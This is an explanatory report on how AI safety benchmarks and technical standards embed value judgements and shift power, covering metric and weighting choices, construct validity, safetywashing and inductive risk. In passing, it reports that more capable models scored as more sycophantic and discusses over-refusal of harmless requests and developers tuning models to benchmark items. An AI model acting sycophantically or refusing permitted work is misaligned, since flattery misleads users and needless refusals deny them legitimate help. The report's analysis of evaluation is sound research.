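# The Political Influence of Benchmarks and Technical Standards in AI Safety Evaluation

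## What are benchmarks and technical standards, and in what sense are they political?

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm, or whether it resists attempts to use it for harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run their own, and buyers, journalists and lawmakers rely on the results. Much of this work depends on benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models, and on technical standards, which are documented, repeatable ways of doing, testing or describing something. Specialists write both, and the work involves deciding which harms to test for, what counts as a safe answer and what result is good enough. Those decisions affect people who had no part in them.

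### The parts of a benchmark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying. A bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface that supported the surveyor's levelling rod, so that height measurements could start from the same point. An AI benchmark similarly gives models a common test. It consists of a set of items, usually questions or requests, each typically paired with a reference answer. The field also calls this answer the "ground truth", although people decided on it. A metric turns a model's answers into a score, which is used to rank it against other models, often on a public leaderboard. Under the definition the review adopts, a community of researchers has typically chosen the test as its shared basis for comparison, so a benchmark is partly an agreement.

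An invented case shows how much can hang on one of these parts. A benchmark holds 500 requests, 400 of them dangerous and 100 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The reference answer is a refusal for the 400 and a helpful reply for the 100, and the metric is the share of items on which the model does the right thing. Model A refuses everything and scores 400 out of 500, or 80%. Model B refuses 300 of the dangerous requests and answers all 100 harmless ones, which also makes 80%. Now change only the metric, so that the two groups of requests count equally. Model A drops to 50% and model B rises to 87.5%. Count only the dangerous requests, and A wins by 100% to 75%. Neither model has changed. The ranking depends on how much a needless refusal matters next to a dangerous answer, and running the test again will not settle that. (Whether a score measures the concept it claims to measure,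 which researchers call construct validity, is a further problem.)

Benchmarks are one of several kinds of safety evaluation. In a benchmark, people make their decisions beforehand and the test then runs without them. In red teaming, people take part throughout, playing the attacker and changing tactics to find any way to bring out harmful behaviour. They can find failures that nobody thought to write into a test set, but another team may find different ones, which makes it hard to compare two models. Human trials measure what people can do with a model's help. Researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how well each group does the task. These trials come closer to the harm itself, but they are slow and expensive. Benchmarks are comparatively cheap, and developers can rerun them throughout a model's development.

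### Standards, habits and guidance

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a sociological study of classification, defines a standard as any set of agreed-upon rules for producing textual or material objects. A standard in this sense spans more than one community and lasts over time. For formal standards, a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization convenes experts to negotiate a text, then publishes it.

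Others arise through use. Eriksson and colleagues recount that one of computer vision's central test images came from the centrefold of the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, because somebody happened to walk in with a copy. Benchmarks often get their standing in a similar way. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that the choices of people who develop and deploy models have turned many benchmarks into de facto standards, whether or not any official body approved them. Bowker and Star observe that a standard may win because it had better marketing or an earlier start, rather than because it was better, and that people then find it difficult and expensive to change.

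Best-practice guidance from an agency or industry group has no legal force of its own, but it can create obligations later, even if its wording never changes and it was meant only as advice. Suppose a health service copies the recommended tests into its tender for a chatbot. A supplier that skips them loses the sale, so it writes the same tests into its contracts with the firm whose model it uses. If the chatbot harms a patient, a court deciding whether the supplier took reasonable care may treat the guidance as a description of what careful firms do. A legislature can go further and cite the document in a statute, much as European Union law gives legal weight to certain formal standards. In Bowker and Star's example from the building trade, an owner who ignores the relevant standards risks a lawsuit from the tenants, and an inspector who applies them badly risks a malpractice suit.

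### Three senses of "political"

People who call a test political can mean different things. They may mean that it is partisan, because someone designed or changed it to help a party or a government. They may mean that it is value-laden, because nobody could have built it without judging what matters, as with the needless refusals above. Or they may mean that it distributes power or costs, so that some people decide while others have to comply or pay.

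A benchmark can be political in one of these senses without being political in the others. A benchmark that nobody uses can be full of value judgements, but it distributes no benefits or burdens. Bowker and Star grant that the victory of VHS over Betamax video cassettes looks free of moral disagreement, but they insist that collective choices of this sort still create jobs for some people and end them for others. A test can also be both value-laden and distributive without anyone having partisan motives. A developer who answers the charge of politics by pointing out that its engineers belong to no party therefore addresses only the partisan sense.

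From here on, this report mostly uses "political" in the value-laden and distributive senses. A *political effect* is a narrower term for a change in who decides, which risks get attention or who bears the costs. The change must be one that would not have occurred without the test or standard. This condition is hard to meet, and much of the writing on the subject skips it.

### Four routes of influence

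Tests can produce such effects through the risks they select. Every benchmark covers some harms and leaves out others, and when a harm is measured, it is easier to track and report, and work on it is easier to fund. In medicine, Eriksson and colleagues describe a study by Blagec and colleagues that compared clinicians' stated needs for AI with existing clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks did not address those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmarks at all. This does not establish that developers neglected those tasks because benchmarks were missing, since a lack of interest in the tasks could explain both.

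Once a benchmark includes a risk, somebody has to define that risk, and the definition can spread widely. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark in which a model continues the opening of a text and a separate scoring service, the Perspective API, rates the result for hateful and toxic language. In practice, "toxic" means whatever Perspective rates highly, including its errors and biases, and larger evaluation suites have adopted the benchmark. According to Branford and Kraft, the service is due to close soon, which is awkward because a widely used definition of toxicity depends on it.

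Developers also change their models to score well on benchmarks. Social scientists call this reactivity, a change in behaviour that occurs because someone is measuring it. Branford and Kraft list praise, downloads, citations and public trust among a lab's rewards for the best score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Benchmarks can influence developers in useful ways. A good test of whether models help people make weapons should lead developers to build safer models, which is a reason to write one. This influence becomes a problem when scores can rise without any improvement in what the test is meant to measure, for instance when developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test items.

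Benchmark scores have the most force when a public institution relies on them to make decisions. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many systems) if the models carry systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which models fall into this category. Scores can also carry authority with the public without a law behind them, as when journalists cite them. Branford and Kraft point to a 2023 *Forbes* story reporting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, outscored 90% of people taking the bar exam. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose criticism Eriksson and colleagues quote, replied in effect that a lawyer's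 job does not consist of answering bar exam questions.

### Can a technical object have politics?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a design can settle a dispute in advance and keep it settled long after the designers have gone. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within those arrangements. He granted that social and economic forces shape technology, but argued that people who look only at those forces will miss the effects of the design itself. His argument applies to the objection that tests are only tools and that the politics lies with the people who pick, reward and enforce them.

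Winner's best-known example comes from Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s, built about two hundred low overpasses across his parkways. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner, who relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, concluded that Moses built them low to keep poor and black New Yorkers who travelled by bus away from his park at Jones Beach.

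Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputed both the motive and the effect. The evidence of motive consists of two interviews by Caro, one conducted almost half a century after the event. As for the effect, American parkways already barred buses and other commercial vehicles, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes.

The evidence has shifted a little since. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, had always doubted the story, as he explained in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He then compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on one of Moses's parkways with 20 on other parkways of the time. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, those on the Moses parkway were substantially lower. That makes a deliberate policy more believable, but buses were still banned. If they could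 not legally use the road, the bridges kept out few people whom the ban didn't already exclude, whatever Moses wanted. At most, the bridges made the exclusion harder to undo, since raising two hundred of them would take far longer than lifting a ban.

Winner's argument does not depend on the bridges, and his less famous example of the mechanical tomato harvester fits benchmarks better. Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester, which lowered costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had claimed that this was a plot. His figures do not separate the machine's effect from other changes in Californian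 farming in those years, so the size of that effect is open to doubt. But the machine clearly favoured growers who could afford it, and a similar mechanism applies to benchmarks. Even if its designers only wanted a harder test, a benchmark that takes a lot of data and computing power to do well on favours the companies that have them over university groups, a concern that Eriksson and colleagues find in the literature.

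The original objection still has some merit. Joerges reports the sociologist Bruno Latour's view that the power of things lies in how people connect them to other things. That seems right for benchmarks, because a dataset has very little effect without a leaderboard, a budget or a law behind it.

Bowker and Star argue that every standard and every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. One of their examples is a classification of nursing work, drawn up by researchers at the University of Iowa, that originally had 336 entries. Much of what nurses do, such as calming patients or preparing them for grief, had left no trace in medical records, and hospitals had included its cost in the price of the room. The classification made this work visible, so that nurses could claim credit for it and researchers could study its results. The designers knew that it could also make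 nurses easier to monitor and let managers take supposedly unskilled tasks away from them. They also faced a harder problem of definition, because it is unclear when humour, which is on the list, counts as a nursing intervention.

Calling a test political is useful only as a comparison with another test that people could have used, including what that test would have left out and whom it would have disadvantaged. Bowker and Star write that every standard inevitably favours some point of view, which they call "not bad, but dangerous". Saying so of a particular standard therefore conveys no information and gives no reason to prefer another. They also think people need standards. Medieval masons built cathedrals without a common system of measurement, and many of the cathedrals fell down, though perhaps for other reasons. Without a common test, an AI developer would choose its own, and everyone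 else would have to trust its report of the result.

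## How does a disputed idea of safety become a score?

A benchmark compares a model's answers with reference answers, so where people disagree about what a safe answer is, someone has to take a side before anyone can test a model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide this work into four levels, using a framework from political science, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. The *background concept* is the whole range of things that people mean by a term. A team narrows it to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that specifies what to look for. The team then builds an *instrument*, made up of the labelling instructions, scoring rules and software that turn observations into numbers, called *measurements*.

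### Value choices at the four levels

Wallach and colleagues use the example of chatbot replies that demean social groups. Choosing this concept is already a value judgement, since a team could have measured another harm to the same groups, such as worse advice. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demean", so the team must decide whose understanding of the word to consider.

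To systematise the concept, the team decides which groups count and how a text demeans them. It might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then list patterns that researchers associate with demeaning language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and add up how often they occur in each reply. A plain sum gives every pattern equal weight. If the team left a group out, nothing the model writes about that group will raise the total. Members of the chosen groups may also notice patterns missing from the list. Wallach and colleagues mention calling disabled people "inspirational", which a team could easily overlook.

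The instrument needs people to label the replies. Sociolinguists spot the patterns well, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) probably cost the least. The team also has to decide which replies to label. Ordinary conversations will probably contain far less demeaning text than replies to deliberate provocation, and the right sample depends on what the team wants to know.

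Someone then decides how to use the measurements. A developer that suppresses every reply with a high total score may also prevent disabled users from getting help writing about their own lives. Wallach and colleagues consider such consequences part of a measurement's validity.

In their view, machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks that offer only general definitions. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Their decisions may have differed, and the final score does not show this.

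Small technical settings can raise the same problem. An evaluator measuring how often a model reproduces passages from its training data must decide whether the minimum length of a passage is 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts as a copy. Both decisions change how much copying the test finds, which matters to anyone in a copyright dispute with the developer.

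Writing the definition down separately lets a patient group or a legislator dispute it in plain language, whereas they would struggle to dispute scoring code. Some practitioners object that current evaluations are flawed but more or less work. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer good enough, given how widely people now use these systems. But their framework leaves the choice of definition open, so two teams could follow it faithfully, disagree about what demeans people, and produce two defensible benchmarks that rank the same models differently.

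### How often designers define and validate what they test

Benchmark designers have no fixed point for checking a measure of harmlessness, as thermometer makers do with the freezing point of water. They therefore need indirect evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity). They can ask experts whether the items cover the important parts of the concept. They can also check whether scores agree with those from other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), differ from scores on tests of other concepts (discriminant validity), and predict what happens outside the test. A benchmark may pass these checks for one use and fail them for another. For example, a test may help engineers compare two versions of a model but be a poor basis for deciding whether to release either.

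In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers define what they mean to measure and give evidence that they measure it. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks. A language model did part of the screening, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that remained. Of these, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

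Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, as often targeting contested ideas such as harmlessness. Any definition of harmlessness will have opponents, so a contested definition is not in itself a defect. It becomes a problem when the designer doesn't mention the disagreement and readers assume the score covers every sense of the word.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, some of which are influential. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reviewers can disagree about whether a definition is contested, so the percentages are approximate. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, since a reader can usually see whether a paper contains one.

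### People, classifiers and models as markers

Even with an agreed definition, people label the same answer differently. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe a study by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. Benchmark designers often need a single label for each item, which they can get by majority vote. If most of the labellers are men, the reference answer may reflect men's threshold for toxicity. Yu and colleagues argue that designers should sometimes keep the disagreement in the data, because it shows who experiences the harm.

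Human labels are slow to collect, so many designers use software to mark the answers. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, takes its scores from a classifier called the Perspective API. The background concept of "toxicity" runs from rudeness to incitement, but Perspective reduces it to a number, which Branford and Kraft describe as the accepted standard. A developer who wants a comparable score has to accept that number. A critic could still argue that some harmless dialect or joke was not toxic, but that would not change the score.

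When Perspective closes, researchers who switch to another classifier will also adopt a different working definition of toxicity, so a change in a model's score could come from the model or from the new classifier. The scale also has no natural unit. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm.

Many newer benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which raises a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tended to rank models more alike when they shared a scoring format than when they were meant to measure the same concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests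 judged by a language model. Similarly, a model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on a different one. Gender bias scores therefore depend a good deal on how the test is designed.

### Weights, averages and pass marks

After the marking, a designer still has to combine the results. In an invented example, Model A complies with 2% of requests for help with self-harm and 20% of requests for help with fraud, while Model B complies with 10% of each. A lower figure is safer.

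| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories count equally | 11% | 10% | B |
| Self-harm counts three times as much as fraud | 6.5% | 10% | A |
| No category may exceed 15% | fails on fraud | passes | B |

The two models tie when self-harm counts 1.25 times as much as fraud. Anyone who gives self-harm more weight than that should prefer A, but the test results cannot show whether that weight is right. Often nobody chooses the weights deliberately. If a benchmark contains 300 self-harm requests and 100 fraud requests, and the designer reports the overall share of unsafe answers, self-harm counts three times as much as fraud. That ratio may only reflect which requests were easier to write.

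Unlike an average, a ceiling for each category prevents a model from making up for a poor record on fraud with a good one on self-harm. This makes sense if different people bear the two harms, since a fraud victim gains nothing from the model's caution about self-harm. But the choice of 15% also needs a defence, because both models would pass at 20% and both would fail at 9%.

With 100 requests in each category, equal weighting compares 22 unsafe answers with 20, a gap that could easily disappear on a second run. The differences within each category are much less likely to be due to chance. A leaderboard that shows only the average would therefore report the least reliable comparison and omit the more informative ones. Branford and Kraft cite related experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi, which found that averaging can conceal a model's weakness in domains where a benchmark has few items.

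A standard metric can also contain a judgement that its users never intended to make. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels 571 records of AI agents (systems that act through software tools) as safe or unsafe. The official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its verdicts are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models in the comparison, even though the program cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one.

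F1 gives no direct credit for correctly clearing a harmless record. Someone who worries only about missed dangers might accept that, but a firm that relied on such a judge would have all its agents blocked. Balanced accuracy, which weights success on safe and unsafe records equally, would give the program a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting each safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were included.

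According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, a single score is also a problem when it combines a model's behaviour with the quality of the evidence, which depends partly on who ran the tests and what access they had. Readers then cannot tell why a system got its score. A developer could in principle offset unsafe answers with good documentation, which would help auditors but not the people who received the answers.

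### How bad, and how often?

Engineers usually describe risk with two quantities, the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. Yu and colleagues looked for both in 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary rates, such as the share of attacks that succeeded. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those cited earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy to justify the distinction. Others relied on the designer's own judgement or labels from a language model, or gave no reason. One author coded the benchmarks and another checked the coding, and the team describes the counts as trends rather than exact measurements.

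A binary rate still involves a judgement about severity. Counting a rude joke and instructions for a poison as one failure each gives them equal weight. Scales with more steps also need justification. AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories come from government regulations and company policies, gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance. Ambiguous responses all score halfway, although some might do nearly as much damage as full compliance.

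As for probability, Yu and colleagues object to treating a failure rate on a benchmark as the chance of failure in use. Benchmark designers decide how many requests of each kind to include, whereas users send some kinds far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the category. They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real chatbot queries. The model refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe in both. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries and violence or extremism only 0.79%. The formula gives about 115 unrefused requests per 10,000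 queries for sexual content and about 12 for violence. (These are the figures in the paper's appendix. The table in its main text attaches both the refusal rates and the results to the opposite categories, apparently by mistake, since they don't follow from the formula there.)

The correction relies on the strong assumptions that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's and that WildChat users resemble everyone else. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and claim only that even rough prevalence figures can change how a reader interprets a benchmark. The formula also gives every unrefused request equal weight, which is a value judgement. A single useful answer about a weapon could matter more than all the sexual content, but it would barely affect the result because such requests are rare.

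Severity can be a further factor, but someone has to supply the number. In one worked example, Yu and colleagues estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for copyright violations at around $10,000. They multiply a 0.6% benchmark failure rate by the share of risky queries, the chance of legal action, the number of queries and the typical damages. Measuring harm by liability makes sense for a platform's accounting, but it gives no weight to injuries for which nobody can sue.

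Yu and colleagues use a different scale in their example on teenagers' mental health. They asked experts to convert a four-level clinical scale, numbered 0 to 3, into severities, which came out as 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level thus counts ten times as much as the lowest level above zero. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the chosen standard in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the calculation assigns 59% of the relevant use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. They present this as an illustration, built on rough estimates of use. Even so, it raises the question of whether a popular product should have to meet a stricter standard than a rarely used one with the same defects, which can't be settled by comparing failure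 rates.

Some safety researchers reject this style of calculation altogether. Yu and colleagues report Dobbe's argument that failures of AI systems emerge from interactions between people, organisations and software, so multiplying probabilities can give false assurance. They reply that the same is true of aviation and nuclear power, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. That reply supports using the estimates to set priorities, but gives much weaker support to a pass mark that depends on the exact figure.

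### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because a model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. If funders or regulators reward high safety scores, a developer might earn the reward just by training a larger model.

To test how far this was possible, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it became its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety and capabilities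 scores. This correlation compares rankings, so 100% means that both scores put the models in the same order and −100% means that the orders are exactly reversed.

They judged what counted as a "high" correlation by comparison with the capability benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark at that level was about as closely correlated with general capability as another capability test would be. They treated anything below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

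| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, with the missing facts supplied | Answering questions about social groups | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −37.3% |
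| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Correlations with the computing power used in training were much the same. Ren and colleagues concluded that many safety benchmarks, though not all, largely measured capability, and that intuition was a poor guide to which ones did. BBQ had included the questions with supplied facts only for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but developers such as Google DeepMind reported the results as evidence of safety.

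An improvement in safety can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers, and its users benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but they argue that safety research should achieve something that ordinary development would not. This is a reasonable test for a funder who wants to pay for extra work, but it is less useful to a hospital that only wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes. As they also say, a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since even random numbers would have one.

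Ren and colleagues class MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test as having low correlations with capability because their values are negative and so fall below the threshold. Yet the sycophancy test's correlation of −66.8% is strong, and it means that more capable models tend to be more sycophantic. Nobody could use that test to pass off greater capability as safety, but its results are not independent of capability.

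The correlation also depends on how the concept is measured. Ren and colleagues used two standard measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy and the other 95.5%. The second, the Brier score, can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but it is misleading for ranking different models because it then mostly reflects which of them answers more questions correctly.

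Later work supports parts of the claim. Desai and colleagues kept 48 of their 56 benchmarks after quality checks. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another, though the relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were a clear exception. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, much as the designers of over-refusal tests would expect. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

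They also found that BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at recognizing when information is missing, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

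Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove the benchmarks are badly designed. Refusal and bias may each cover several separate things, so two sound tests of different parts may disagree. The researchers' comparisons also do not control for general ability, which affects performance on many benchmarks at once.

Wang and colleagues' work on agents shows why any single correlation should be treated with caution. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy correlated with a standard knowledge test at +0.71, but for the same models, the share of harmless records correctly cleared correlated with that test at only +0.16. In an earlier stage of the study, with nine models, the second correlation had been +0.85. Safetywashing can therefore appear or disappear depending on the metric and models chosen, and Ren and colleagues' percentages describe one group of models from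 2024 rather than a permanent property of each benchmark.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can improve safety separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. Agreement between tests is easier to find when the concept is narrow. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a separate test of whether models answer forbidden questions under attack. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the results correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, with a wide margin of uncertainty. They interpret this as agreement about compliance with harmful requests and make no claim about safety in general. Benchmarks disagreed more widely about individual models. Of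 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first for safety on AgentHarm but last on R-Judge at recognizing harmless records.

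## Why do scores and standards look neutral, and are they?

A change of metric can move a model from first place to last, yet a published score rarely looks like the result of anybody's choice. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a study of engineers, accountants and actuaries. He argued that much of the pressure on officials to use numbers came from outsiders rather than from the success of numbers in physics. In his account, experts adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them and they lack the power to insist on their own judgement.

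Porter wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps' projects, and it responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers made similar calculations, but they belonged to a secure elite and could use more discretion.

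Porter called this kind of rule-following mechanical objectivity. It limits favouritism because two clerks who apply the same rule should get the same answer, though both may be wrong. Likewise, anyone who runs a benchmark in the same way should get roughly the same score, whether or not the score has much to do with harm. His account explains why a distrusted company or a new government institute would want such a test, but it doesn't show that they would do better without one. The Corps' opponents could at least check its sums, which they could not have done with an engineer's intuition.

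*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations also gain authority from their association with formal standards. Standards bodies earn trust partly through expertise and partly through procedures such as voting rules and balanced representation. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then evaluate whether a product meets it. AI developers often publish evaluations without an agreed standard, and policymakers may treat the results as though there were one. Formal standards can also mislead. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) argues that the expertise behind international standards can obscure the politics of making them.

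One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that testing was far less developed for AI than for aircraft and cars, and that the government should fund research on measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation and keeping industry experts at the centre of it. But a supporter of regulation could say the same thing, since laws that rely on testing require reliable tests.

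### What disappears between the paper and the purchase

When Google announced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it reported 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two companies had obtained these figures in different ways. Google's model had produced 32 lines of reasoning for each question before settling on an answer, whereas GPT-4 had seen five worked examples and answered once. Google's technical report also compared the models on equal terms:

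| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 lines of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Either model could therefore rank first. Google's announcement labeled the methods in small type, but few people would repeat those labels when quoting the headline figure.

Benchmark scores appear in government purchasing as well as in announcements. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires US agencies buying a language model to ask for its model, system or data cards, which are summary documents that often include benchmark scores. The memo's minimum list does not require the method behind each score, so an official comparing two vendors could easily compare scores produced by different methods.

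Google presented the MMLU result under the heading "general" capability. Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), uses this example to argue that capabilities are "contested constructions". A company picks a test, names it after a broad human ability and presents the score as a measure of that ability, partly to attract investment. A failed demonstration can be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after the Bard chatbot made an error in a product showcase.

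The choice of metric can make gradual improvement look like a sudden new ability. Grill discusses research into "emergent" capabilities, which seem to arrive abruptly as models grow. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows a leap, even though the share of correct digits has risen steadily.

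Grill also describes capabilities as "situated accomplishments", because what a model can do depends on who is using it and how. Some users found that promising a chatbot a tip improved its answers. One ChatGPT user got a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, but someone with other symptoms and a different prompt could get a dangerously wrong answer. Grill suggests more modest names for scores, such as "test agreement" instead of "accuracy", and wants evaluators to ask what performance is good enough, in what context and for whom.

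A model can have a capability regardless of how a benchmark describes it. If it writes a program that breaks into a computer, the break-in harms the computer's owner whatever the benchmark is called. Grill's argument is strongest against broad labels such as "general" or "reasoning", and weaker against a narrow test whose result can be checked independently. Even a narrow test doesn't settle how good a result has to be.

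### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we should demand much stronger evidence to declare that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to declare that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

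A simple calculation shows how this applies to a dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a model that has the capability, and *F* the cost of restricting one that does not. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and restricting it an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

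*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a danger is as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 50%. If missing a danger is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. Two evaluators who both put the probability at 10% can reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

A pass mark is usually applied to a score, which only estimates what a model can do. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 40% of tasks of a certain kind, and the model solves 18 of the 50 in the test, or 36%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%, so the model's true rate could be on either side of the pass mark. Whether to release the model then depends on whether the developer requires proof of danger before restricting it or proof of safety before releasing it.

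In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It could no longer clearly rule that out, so it accepted a greater risk of unnecessary restrictions to reduce the risk of missing a danger.

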